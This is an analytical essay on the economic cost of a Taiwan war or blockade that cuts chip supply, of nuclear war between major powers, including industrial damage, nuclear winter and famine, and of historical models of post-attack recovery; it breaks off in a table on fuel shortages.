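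Bloomberg Economics published an earlier version of the model in 2024, using older data and a different method for trade. It gave a loss of 10.2 percent in a war, or 14 percent if all production using chips stopped. The similar results suggest that the choice of trade model matters little, but they don't test the rule on chip supply, which both versions share. The economists acknowledged in 2024 that other countries might raise production or manufacturers might work around missing parts.

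The rule could also be too mild. Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces more than 90 percent of advanced chips. Bloomberg's figure for the whole island is 62 percent, so the two sources must define "advanced" differently. The higher figure may be more accurate for the very newest chips.

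An average also doesn't show who gets the remaining chips. In a planning exercise that Leonard describes, European officials imagined Taiwan's chip exports falling by half. They were confident that their economies would survive, until the participants representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would take all the remaining chips. Taiwan would have little choice, because it depends on American military support. According to Leonard, pacemakers and insulin pumps would be among the products in acutely short supply. A rich country with first claim on the chips would presumably still get these devices.

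### What the estimate leaves out

Bloomberg's economists assume the war stays within the Asia-Pacific region, with no attacks on the American or Chinese mainland and no use of nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that a real war would carry significant risks of escalation. If such a war became nuclear, the loss of chips would be a minor part of the harm.

They also leave out bans on Chinese exports of critical minerals and magnets, which they would expect almost at once. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) named rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, as a particular point of friction in trade. Electric motors need those magnets, so a carmaker with plenty of chips could still have to stop production.

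The assumed financial shock might be too small, because a past crisis is a poor guide to what investors would do if TSMC went offline. Large technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, and TSMC's ten biggest customers are worth $14 trillion.

The economists thought a few months of fighting was plausible but counted a full year for simplicity, which raises the estimate. They also stopped counting after that year, which lowers it, because a world without Taiwan's plants would still be short of chips. Stockpiled chips could reduce the losses in the first months, but the model leaves them out, and in the blockade scenario the economists expect inventories to run down within weeks.

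### Two shocks that happened

The chip shortage after 2020 involved no destroyed factories. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic stopped people buying cars, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of laptops and phones. When buyers returned, the carmakers had to wait for chips. They made 7.7 million fewer cars in 2021 as a result, around a tenth of a normal year's output. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint of the 2024 Bloomberg report, calls the episode a small glimpse of what is at stake.

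It also weakens the golden-screw rule somewhat. Carmakers put their scarce chips into their most profitable models and sold some cars without features such as heated seats, so revenue fell less than the number of cars did. Manufacturers would do the same in a war, but leaving out such features would not help much if two-thirds of the chips were gone.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a closer parallel, because a war suddenly cut off a product that most of the world needs. Oil flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May, according to the IEA. In April the agency's head, Fatih Birol, put the world's net loss of oil at 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the oil shocks of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026).

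The economic damage was far smaller than that comparison suggests. In April, the IMF's chief economist said the fund had planned to forecast world growth of 3.4 percent for 2026 but cut the figure to 3.1 percent because of the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the forecast was still 3.1 percent in October, even though the conflict had lasted longer than expected and oil had stayed above $100 a barrel. The 0.3-point cut is about an eighteenth of the 5.3 percent loss that Bloomberg's economists expect from a blockade of Taiwan.

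Refiners coped by finding other suppliers and routes, and the world drew on its oil stocks. IEA figures show that by the autumn, observed stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. By November the agency expected a surplus in the last quarter of the year as Gulf exports recovered, according to Reuters' *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026).

Chip users would have fewer such options. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are hard to stockpile or swap for one another, because a company that changes its supplier has to alter its software and get its product certified again. A refinery can replace Kuwaiti crude with Brazilian crude at some cost, but an iPhone processor has no substitute until someone designs one.

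Strong investment in AI also helped the world economy through the 2026 oil shock. The IMF credited it with much of the year's resilience, and especially with better forecasts in countries that supply AI hardware. That investment buys chips, many of which come from Taiwan, so a blockade would remove this support.

Even so, the Hormuz episode is a reason to doubt the largest estimates for a war that stays contained. Losing about an eighth of the world's oil cut the output of oil-using industries by less than the eighth that a golden-screw rule would have implied, because people found workarounds that were hard to foresee. Chips are much less interchangeable than oil, so the loss would be greater, but it is hard to believe that nobody would find a workaround for a full year.

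### Replacing the plants

The length of the shortage would depend on what happened to Taiwan's factories. A blockade might leave them intact but idle, because Taiwan imports its energy and the chemicals and gases that the plants use. Bloomberg's economists think restarting exports could then take months. In a war, missiles might hit plants near military targets, and cyberattacks could cut off the plants' power.

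A Chinese victory would not restore the supply either. As Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace*, the plants cannot work without Dutch and Japanese machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Kumar adds that ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely, and that a US Army journal has published a call to bomb TSMC's plants if China invades. Some people in Washington might rather lose the factories than see China run them.

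That leaves plants elsewhere, and TSMC's site in Arizona gives the best evidence of how long they take. The company announced it in 2020 and began making chips in volume there in late 2024, more than four years later. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes the state of the site on 5 December 2026:

- The first plant makes chips on a 4-nanometre process, including more than 100 million for Apple in 2026.
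- Builders finished the second in 2025, but TSMC expects volume production only in the second half of 2027.
- The third should reach volume production by the end of the decade.
- Work on the fifth began on 4 December, with no date for production.

The fourth plant was in site preparation in July, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. A finished building still needs equipment, which TSMC planned to start moving into the second plant at the end of 2026, and engineers must then adjust the process until most of the chips work. Focus Taiwan reports that strong demand from American customers persuaded the company to bring production there forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027. TSMC had the money to speed up the work, and it saved perhaps a year.

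According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona will hold around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for chips at 2 nanometres and below once the company has built all the plants it had announced, but most of these plants do not exist yet. Arizona also lacks an advanced-packaging plant, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product, though TSMC began early construction work on one in 2026.

TSMC also has a working plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which it says has made chips in volume since the end of 2024. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to add 3-nanometre production there. Kumamoto is much closer to Taiwan than Arizona is, and Japan hosts American bases that China might attack. In Germany, TSMC is building a €10 billion plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, to supply mainly carmakers and industry.

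Chatham House says that alternative sources of supply will take decades to build, while a design expert told Newkirk and colleagues it would take about two years. Judging by Arizona, a new site takes four or five years in peacetime, and less if the building already stands. An emergency could shorten the wait for permits and machines, but every government would be ordering from the same few suppliers while many of the most experienced engineers were trapped in Taiwan. Kumar reports that the United States has considered plans to evacuate them. If the war destroys the plants, two to five years seems a reasonable estimate for the shortage of the newest chips, with mature chips recovering sooner.

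### How likely a war or blockade is

Bloomberg's economists consider the probability of a full invasion low for now but rising, and that of a total blockade also low. Of their five scenarios, they think the most likely is a further increase in tension short of a crisis, which would reduce world output by only 0.2 percent in the first year.

American officials have recently become less worried that China will invade Taiwan soon. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence community said that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and still preferred to gain control without force. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October, officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. They cited an anti-corruption purge that has delayed military preparations, and China's wish to see the result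 of Taiwan's 2028 election. They saw more danger after that election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

The US senator Tammy Duckworth thinks an economic blockade in 2028 is more likely than an invasion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of any war.

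None of these judgements includes a numerical probability, so they can't be used to calculate an expected loss. If the chance of war were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss would be about $106 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of world output.

If the danger grows from 2028, as the officials suggest, the second Arizona plant will have been running for only a few months, the third will still be years from full production, and most of the world's leading-edge chips will still come from Taiwan.

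## Nuclear war between major powers

Bloomberg's economists assumed that nobody would use nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. In a nuclear war, blast and fire would wreck the plants near each explosion within hours and kill many of their workers. Over the following weeks, undamaged factories would run out of parts made in the ruined cities, and they would have lost their customers there. Trade would shrink as ports, banks and insurers stopped working. If the fires sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere, the next harvests would fail, and the people needed to repair the damage would be cold and hungry.

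Even one nuclear explosion could do economic damage far outside the city it hit, because companies in the same industry tend to settle near one another. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) summarises a briefing by the British non-profit Article 36 on a 100-kiloton weapon, about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Such a weapon could kill or injure around 300,000 people, and it could cripple a whole sector of the national economy if that sector's plants were in one region.

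### From warheads to wrecked plant

Very few researchers have tried to quantify the industrial damage from a nuclear war. In *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) calculate the radius within which a warhead destroys buildings and compare it with a map of industrial sites. They then use data from past disasters to estimate how much output would be lost with the destroyed sites.

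The distance grows much more slowly than the energy of the weapon. A blast wave spreads through a volume, so it takes eight times the energy to double the radius at which the wave can knock down a given building. The destroyed area therefore grows with the energy raised to the power 2/3. Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* uses a rule of thumb of 20 square miles, or 52 square kilometres, for one megaton (1,000 kilotons). For the sizes of warhead that Blouin and colleagues consider, the rule gives:

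- 15 kilotons: 52 × 0.015^(2/3), or about 3 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre
- 100 kilotons: about 11 square kilometres, a radius of 1.9 kilometres
- 800 kilotons: about 45 square kilometres, a radius of 3.8 kilometres

Fire can destroy a much larger area than a rule for blast alone gives. At Hiroshima, a bomb of about 15 kilotons burned roughly 11 square kilometres, more than three times the rule's figure. Blouin and colleagues base their radius on historical data and fire modelling, so it should capture more of this damage.

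They then take the locations of industrial sites from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit. This is practical because no government publishes a complete list of the world's factories. But volunteers have mapped some countries more thoroughly than others, and a site's outline on a map does not show how hard the plant inside would be to replace, so losing a warehouse can look much the same as losing the only plant that makes a vital chemical.

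### Why a small loss of plant stops so much production

To get from lost plant to lost output, Blouin and colleagues fit a power law to seven historical disruptions, which Jehn describes as ranging from major hurricanes to the Second World War. A power law has the form

*D* = *a* × *L*^*b*

where *L* is the share of plant out of action, *D* is the share of output lost, and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the data. If *b* is less than 1, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

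Jehn gives one point from an earlier version of the fit, in which losing about 3 percent of the world's plant costs 24 percent of its output. One point cannot fix two constants. But if the loss of all plant also means the loss of all output, *a* must be 1, and *b* is ln 0.24 / ln 0.03, or 0.41. On that curve, losing 10 percent of plant costs 0.10^0.41 of output, which is 39 percent. The fitted constants may differ, but the curve illustrates the shape:

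| Plant out of action | Output lost on the illustrative curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 3% | 24% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 26% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% |

The first 1 percent of damage reduces output far more than any later 1 percent. This could happen because factories depend on suppliers. Suppose warheads destroy 3 percent of all factories at random, and every factory depends on eight suppliers that it cannot replace. A factory can work only if it and all eight suppliers survive, and the chance of that is 0.97^9, or 76 percent. About 24 percent of factories would therefore stop. Stocks of parts and alternative suppliers would reduce the loss, while longer supply chains would increase it.

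Japan's earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 offer a peacetime comparison. Carvalho and co-authors used records of which firms bought from which to trace the shock along supply chains. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, the four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.7 percent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 3.1 percentage points. That by itself would have cut national growth by 0.15 points, but Japan's growth fell by about 0.8 points, more than five times as much.

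The loss was amplified, but much less than on the illustrative curve, where a 0.15 percent loss reduces output by 7 percent. Part of the gap arises because annual growth averages the sharp fall in spring with months of recovery. Japan's industrial production fell by about 15 percent in March 2011 alone. The power law may therefore describe the worst weeks after a disaster better than the following year, and its results for nuclear war are best read the same way.

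### Two wars in numbers

In the smaller of Blouin and colleagues' two scenarios, India and Pakistan each strike the other's cities with 85 warheads of 15 kilotons. India loses about 5 percent of its industrial output and Pakistan about 22 percent. Pakistan's loss is larger because the same number of warheads falls on a much smaller economy.

In the other scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons, using a target list from public sources. By the rule of thumb above, they would flatten 0.25 to 1 percent of American land, even if none of the destroyed areas overlapped. Yet the country would lose about 58 percent of its industrial output, because factories are in and around the targets. On the illustrative curve, that loss of output corresponds to losing about a quarter of the country's industrial plant.

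Blouin and colleagues assume that Russia suffers in proportion and estimate that the world's industrial output would fall by at least 20 percent. If the two countries make about a fifth of the world's industrial goods, their own losses account for 0.58 × 20, or about 12 percentage points. The other 8 or more come from lost trade, as surviving countries lose suppliers and customers. The researchers expect a substantially larger loss if the war spreads to other NATO countries, the financial system fails, or either side sets off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

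An earlier version gave different figures.

| Loss of industrial output | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| India, after war with Pakistan | 1.5% | about 5% |
| Pakistan, after war with India | 8% | about 22% |
| World, after a US–Russia war | 25% | at least 20% |

In the earlier abstract, Blouin and colleagues reported a loss of 3 percent of the world's industrial plant and derived from it a 25 percent loss of output. The latest version gives a loss for each country and adds the effects of trade. The estimated India and Pakistan losses roughly tripled, and the estimate for the world changed from a central figure to a minimum.

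That change matters because the curve flattens, so it gives different answers at different scales. Suppose again that the two countries have a fifth of the world's plant. Destroying 3 percent of the world's plant then means destroying 15 percent of theirs, which cuts their output by 46 percent on the illustrative curve. That is about 9 percent of the world's output, whereas applying the curve to the world as a whole gives 24 percent. The second calculation treats a factory in Brazil as if it relied on plants in Ohio as heavily as a factory in Indiana does. Applying the curve to each country and then estimating the trade effects separately is more believable.

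### What spreads to other countries

Three members of the same research group, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, took up the financial side. Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, treat countries as points joined by their trade. A country that loses a share ξ of its economic capacity passes on a loss to each trading partner, equal to the value of their trade multiplied by

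*T*(ξ) = αξ / (α + 2ξ − 1)

where α is a constant fitted to past data. If α were 2, a country that had lost 10 percent of its capacity would pass on 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent, of the value of each trading relationship. A partner with $10 billion of trade would lose about $1.7 billion. The partner then passes on its own loss in the same way, and some of it returns to the country where the trouble began.

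The estimate for an India–Pakistan war starts with the industrial losses and deaths from the earlier version, which has 33 million dead in India and 24 million in Pakistan. Multiplying the deaths by GDP per person and adding the lost industry gives a starting loss of 2.7 percent of GDP for India and 11.6 percent for Pakistan. Deaths account for most of the loss, including about 2.3 of India's 2.7 points. From these starting losses, the model gives a median world loss of $812 billion. With the latest industry figures and the same deaths, the starting losses would be about 3.6 and 14.5 percent, and the world's loss would also be larger.

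The $812 billion is less than 1 percent of world output, while Bloomberg's economists expect a war over Taiwan to cost 9.6 percent. Measured in money alone, a chip shortage would be more than ten times as bad as a nuclear war that killed 57 million people, so GDP is a poor way to rank these catastrophes. The comparison also understates the damage from nuclear war, because Gajewski and colleagues leave out its effects on climate and harvests.

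They fitted α to the 2007–09 recession, when the model's predictions for individual countries accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their losses. They acknowledge that the model cannot show a country gaining from a crisis or escaping one. If importers and exporters found other partners for all their trade with India and Pakistan, only those two countries would lose anything. Real companies would find some new partners, but not at once.

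Neither scenario includes a nuclear strike on Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so most of the world's leading-edge chip plants could still be standing after either war. A war between the United States and Russia would cut those plants off from American design software, and from Dutch machines too if it spread to Europe. Chips would be scarce, but so would medicines, fuel and spare parts for almost everything. This supports Legend2440's view that the cause of a chip shortage would matter more than the shortage itself. A war could also do enormous harm without ending chipmaking everywhere.

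### How much weight the 58 percent can bear

The curve has two constants and was fitted to only seven cases, so one unusual disaster can shift the result a good deal, and little data remains to test whether a power law is the right shape. Researchers are also more likely to study disasters that upset the wider economy than ones whose losses stayed local, which would make the fitted amplification too strong.

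In other ways, past disasters understate the damage a nuclear war could do. After a hurricane, the rest of the country sends crews, fuel and spare parts. In the Second World War, the bombing of Germany lasted years, and workers repaired plants between raids. Nuclear strikes could do more damage in an afternoon, and radioactive fallout could keep repair crews away. Companies also depend on distant suppliers more than they did in the 1940s. The number of trade agreements has grown from around 50 in the 1950s to nearly 400, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, links to a more interconnected world economy (NTI, 2025).

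The assumption of proportional damage in Russia matters less for the world total than for Russia itself. Russia's industrial output is a small fraction of America's, so whether it lost 40 or 75 percent would change the direct effect on world output by well under a percentage point. The trade effects could change more, because Russia exports oil, gas, grain and fertiliser that other countries would struggle to replace.

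A nuclear war fought mainly against missile silos and airfields would leave far more industry standing than one against cities. Blouin and colleagues' scenario aims more than 2,000 warheads at the United States alone. The largest exchange in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, involves 2,000 in total. The National Academies' committee assumed that each country would hold back half its arsenal. The Cipher Brief quotes the committee's view that most strikes would aim at military sites, and that today's more accurate, lower-yield weapons would probably do less damage to civilian buildings.

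The committee did not estimate industrial losses itself. It found that researchers lack the data, understanding and models to link a particular nuclear war to precise effects on society. Most economic models assume that markets stay close to balance, with supply and demand adjusting gradually. Existing models cannot represent the aftermath of a nuclear war, when prices, jobs, roads and food supplies would all change within days and millions of people might move.

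The National Academies committee describes the harm spreading in much the same way as above, but adds that people could worsen it through hoarding and unrest or reduce it through cooperation. Trade links can spread the harm, but they can also limit it, because a country with many suppliers can turn to the ones that survive. A curve fitted to seven past disasters can't account for these choices, so the 58 percent is best read as a rough estimate that more than half of output could be lost, and the actual loss could be much larger or smaller.

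### Soot and the dispute over it

Burning cities release soot, and the heat of a large fire can carry some of it upwards. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, rain cannot wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise higher, and it can stay there for years. The result is nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness even far from the explosions. In severe simulations, the world's average temperature drops by about 7 °C in the first month.

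Simulations of a war between the United States and Russia typically put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that this soot would block so much sunlight that the UV-B radiation reaching the ground would fall by roughly 90 percent within six months. Years later, as the soot thinned, UV-B would rise above its usual level because the war would also have damaged the ozone layer. A regional war between India and Pakistan would produce much less soot, and the paper finds that the increase in UV-B would then start soon after the explosions and be greatest at high latitudes. Farmers and repair crews would be exposed to the higher UV-B because they have to work outdoors.

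Researchers mostly agree about how a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate, but they disagree about how much would get there. To estimate it, they multiply the area that burns by the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot produced per kilogram burned and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each of those five numbers could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 32. The National Academies committee found that fires and emissions were among the least certain steps between the explosion and its effects on people, and called for organised comparisons of rival models, like those climate scientists already run.

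In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for a crowded Asian city and had stopped its simulation too soon. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) argue in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that even a limited war could disrupt the climate and food supplies, and that governments should have to account for this in their nuclear strategies.

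Arsenals have shrunk, which supports the sceptics. In 1985 an American study considered an exchange of 25,100 weapons with a total yield of up to 8,500 megatons, according to the National Academies. The 2,030 warheads in Blouin and colleagues' American scenario total at most about 1,600 megatons. But cities have grown and now contain different building materials, so old estimates of how much fuel they contain may be too high or too low.

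The amount of soot and the industrial damage also both depend on which targets are hit. Warheads aimed at cities would produce soot and destroy factories, while those aimed at remote missile silos would do little of either. A country that lost most of its industry would therefore probably face the coldest years as well.

More of the evidence can now be checked because *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated climate and food effects for other researchers to use. The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, whose final report is due in 2027. The panel was still taking evidence on 17 September 2026, when researchers presented the results that became *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026). Radiation from such an explosion could disable satellites, and a participant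 suggested that the researchers also study collisions between the disabled satellites.

### Hunger and the grain trade

The smallest scenario that researchers commonly model is a limited regional war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot. The National Academies committee cites estimates that this much soot would cool the world by up to 1.8 °C and reduce rain and snow by 8 percent. Production of the major crops would fall by 3 to 16 percent on average over the next five years. Losses would be largest north of 30°N, an area that includes most of the United States, Europe and northern China.

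Those figures assume that farmers still have their usual labour, fuel, fertiliser and seeds, which they would not have after a large war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* points out that falling industrial production would reduce supplies of fertiliser and pesticides, and so cut yields by more than the cold alone would. Hungry workers would then make even less fertiliser, so industrial collapse and crop failure would reinforce each other.

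Trade can turn a modest shortage in an exporting country into a severe one for importers. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If the harvest falls by 30 percent and the government feeds its own people first, exports fall to zero. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) studies such losses with a network model of the trade in major crops. With the sunlight reduction that a nuclear war could cause, many countries lost between 50 and 100 percent of their food imports. A loss of infrastructure alone was also catastrophic in the model, but less severe.

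The best-known estimate of the resulting famine, by Xia and colleagues (2022), is that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. This estimate assumes that international food trade stops completely and that people adapt only a little. By contrast, Jehn describes a 2022 study by Hochman and colleagues in which trade continues as usual after a smaller India–Pakistan war. In that study, the world's calorie supply falls by 10 to 12 percent, and staple food prices spike but soon come down as farmers switch from livestock and vegetables to grain. The study leaves out the bombs' direct destruction, although India is a large food exporter.

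The truth probably lies between those assumptions. Governments would restrict exports, as they often do when food is short, but some would keep trading with allies and neighbours. Fishing could not make up the difference. Fishing fleets also need diesel, and the National Academies committee cites a model in which the world's wild fish catch falls by 30 percent after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.

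Farmers could recover part of the loss by planting differently. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* that changing which crops grow where could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. For maize, PreventionWeb reports that varieties suited to cooler, shorter seasons raised world production by 10 percent compared with no adaptation, though the researchers warned that there might not be enough of the right seed. Both plans require producing seed and moving it across continents in time for planting, which is harder when fuel and transport have failed.

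How quickly industry could restart would also depend on how many people survived. Rethink Priorities (2019) estimated that nuclear explosions would directly kill 51 million people in NATO countries and Russia, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 75 million. That is about one person in twenty, so most of the workforce would survive the explosions. But a famine as large as the one Xia and colleagues describe would kill most of the people who knew how to run the surviving plants.

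### How likely such a war is

Nobody can directly measure the chance of nuclear war between major powers, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras describes four ways of estimating it: studying past crises, asking experts, calculating the odds of each step that could lead to war, and applying complex systems theory. He treats them as complementary because each has serious weaknesses.

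As a starting point, a standard formula estimates the chance of an event in the next year as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. For 81 years without a nuclear attack, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. One recent calculation puts the chance that any nuclear weapon is detonated as an act of war at 1.31 percent a year. The formula treats the year of the Cuban missile crisis as no more dangerous than a quiet year in the 1990s.

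Most of that chance covers events much smaller than the wars described here, down to the use of a single weapon. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates by experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, or about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year if spread evenly over 21 years.

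An India–Pakistan war on the scale that Blouin and colleagues modelled would count towards those figures, so the chance of a war between the United States and Russia must be lower. But a risk of 0.24 percent a year adds up to about 7 percent over thirty years, which is how long LaurieWired imagined the world's last computers would take to wear out.

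## Whether a bombed economy could restart

A country that lost half its industrial output in a nuclear war might regain it within a decade or keep losing more. From the 1950s to the 1980s the US government paid economists and engineers to work out which was more likely. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed some thirty years of this work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the disaster agency FEMA. Most of the early studies predicted recovery. By the 1980s, other researchers had models in which a far smaller attack left the United States poor for decades.

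### Stores against repairs

Much of the later work drew on an idea from Sidney Winter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Survivors would at first live on food, fuel and parts left over from before the war. To recover, they would have to rebuild enough industry to live on new production before those stores ran out.

Winter called an economy viable if, without outside help, it could support its workers well enough to keep them working, meet its fixed commitments and maintain its plant and stocks. For a given number of workers there is a break-even amount of plant, which is the *K* that solves

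*L* × *f*(*K*/*L*) = *cL* + *dK* + *R*

- *L* is the number of workers.
- *K* is the amount of plant.
- *f*(*K*/*L*) is output per worker, which rises when each worker has more plant to use.
- *c* is what it takes to support one worker for a period, such as a year.
- *d* is the share of plant that wears out in that period.
- *R* is the output that goes to fixed commitments, such as defence or care for disabled people.

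An economy with more plant than the break-even amount can recover even if its warehouses are empty, because it has output left over to invest. If it has less, the survivors need a store of food and would have to raise *K* to the break-even amount before the store ran out. A store of size *S* could feed the workforce for *S*/(*cL*) periods with no new food.

*Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963) sets out limits on what an economy could produce and makes no forecasts. Winter warned that such a simple calculation would probably be too optimistic. It treats all plant as interchangeable, but a war would leave too much of some kinds and too little of others.

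An invented example shows how much the loss of one facility could matter. A damaged region needs 100 units of food and other essentials a month and has 420 units in store. Its refinery is in ruins, so its farms and factories lack fuel and produce only 40 units a month. They could produce 110 with the refinery working. Until it works again, the region must take 60 units a month from its stores, which will last seven months.

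If the repair takes six months, 60 units are left when the refinery reopens. The region then produces 10 units a month more than it needs, so it can start to rebuild its stocks.

If the repair takes nine months, the stores run out with two months of work still to do. Suppose that people who get 40 percent of what they need can do only 40 percent of their normal work, whether at the refinery or on the farms. In the eighth month the repair crews do 0.4 of a month's work. Output in the ninth month falls to 40 percent of 40 units, or 16, so the crews do only 0.16 of a month's work, and 0.064 in the tenth. However long they go on, the total of 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … never exceeds 0.67 of a month, so they never finish the two months of work needed to reopen the refinery.

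Real people would react before the seventh month. If they could work normally on 80 units a month, strict rationing from the start would make the stores last ten and a half months, long enough to finish the nine-month repair. Some people would leave or die, and the region would then need less. If the stores ran out before the repair was finished, the region might still end up with a smaller, poorer economy that could feed itself but had no refinery.

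### The case for recovery

Paul Clark, also at RAND, made one of the earliest estimates in 1958. He assumed that an attack of 1,500 megatons completely destroyed the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, with a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. Clark estimated that the rest of the country could still produce 56 percent of the old output in the first year. After ten years it would produce 89 percent if it invested at a steady rate, or 128 percent if it held consumption constant for the first five years and put the difference into new plant.

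To get these figures, Clark divided the economy into nine sectors and assumed each would produce in proportion to its surviving plant. This assumption was optimistic, because in the disasters that Blouin and colleagues later studied, output fell by a much larger share than plant did.

In 1973 Dresch and Baum, of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), published a more detailed model with 15 sectors. They assumed that:

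- new plant took two years to build, and 5 percent of existing plant wore out each year
- each extra dollar of annual output required $1.50 or $2 of new plant
- planners put investment wherever it would add most to future output
- government policy held down personal consumption.

They concluded that the country would need up to a decade to regain its old output after a heavy attack. They asked readers to treat the result with caution until someone had checked it with a more detailed model.

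In *Nuclear Crash*, an MIT study, Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987) objected that Dresch and Baum had assumed their conclusion. The SRI report acknowledged that its model was designed to produce steady growth after the second year, and justified this by supposing that firm government control would prevent the usual economic upsets. The recovery curves therefore have much the same shape for attacks of 250 and 1,250 megatons. Even after the 250-megaton attack, modelled output was still below its old level nine years later.

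The strangest result came from a run in which 250 megatons fell on oil refineries. Output was 24 percent of normal in the first year and 22 percent in the second, then jumped to 61 percent in the third and reached 94 percent in the fifth. The jump occurs because the model replaces all the refineries at once after a two-year wait, although building them would take fuel the country did not have. Dresch and Baum called their figures upper limits on recovery, which is the best way to read them. Their model also does not cover how people would live through two years at less than a quarter of normal output.

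Another study in Hill's review, by Bernard Sobin, shows why the optimists trusted well-chosen investment. Sobin calculated that after a large attack on cities, the surviving resources could support 151 million people. Spending $295 million on new plant in four food industries (canning fruit and vegetables, milling flour, milling rice and processing oilseeds) would raise that to 200 million. This is encouraging if somebody builds the plants in time, but it also means that 49 million people could die because of a small gap in industrial capacity.

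### The refineries

People on both sides of the argument worried about oil refining because it was concentrated in so few places. According to Sastry and colleagues, half of American refining capacity in the 1980s lay in 21 small target areas, and 90 weapons could have destroyed 95 percent of it. Stephen Allen of SRI had found the same weakness in 1969. In one of Allen's simulations, 50 three-megaton weapons aimed at refineries left more than 96 percent of the population alive and 89 percent of manufacturing standing, but output fell further than when the targets were machinery, chemicals or metals.

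The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes a Soviet strike that leaves the United States with about a third of its refining capacity and little means of importing oil. Many industries can make up for lost capacity by running their remaining plants harder, but a typical refinery can raise its output by only about 4 percent that way. Restoring supplies would take years, partly because the attack would kill many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries.

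The government would ration fuel, putting the armed forces, farms, railways and emergency services first. Carmakers, airlines, motels and suburban builders would lose most of their business. The analysts thought the result could resemble the mass unemployment of 1929–33, but they still expected the economy to recover eventually.

Sastry and colleagues modeled a slightly different attack and reached a much darker conclusion. In their scenario, 239 weapons with less than 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal's destructive power hit refineries, ports, pipelines and oil reserves. The explosions killed about 20 million people but destroyed only 8 percent of manufacturing capacity. The researchers then entered this damage into a computer model of the American economy, commissioned by FEMA, in which shortages in one sector feed back into the others. In the simulation, output fell by more than half in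 the first year because trucks and trains had no fuel. Almost 60 percent of the population died within two years, mostly of hunger, because food could not get from the middle of the country to the coastal cities.

They had first tested the model on a simpler case, an attack that killed 40 percent of the population and destroyed 40 percent of all plant. They then added a fuel shortage and varied only how long the shortage limited transport. The outcomes follow the same pattern as those for the invented region with its refinery.

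| How long the fuel shortage limited transport | Output over the following 25 years |
|---|---|
| No added shortage | Regained its old level after about 25 years |
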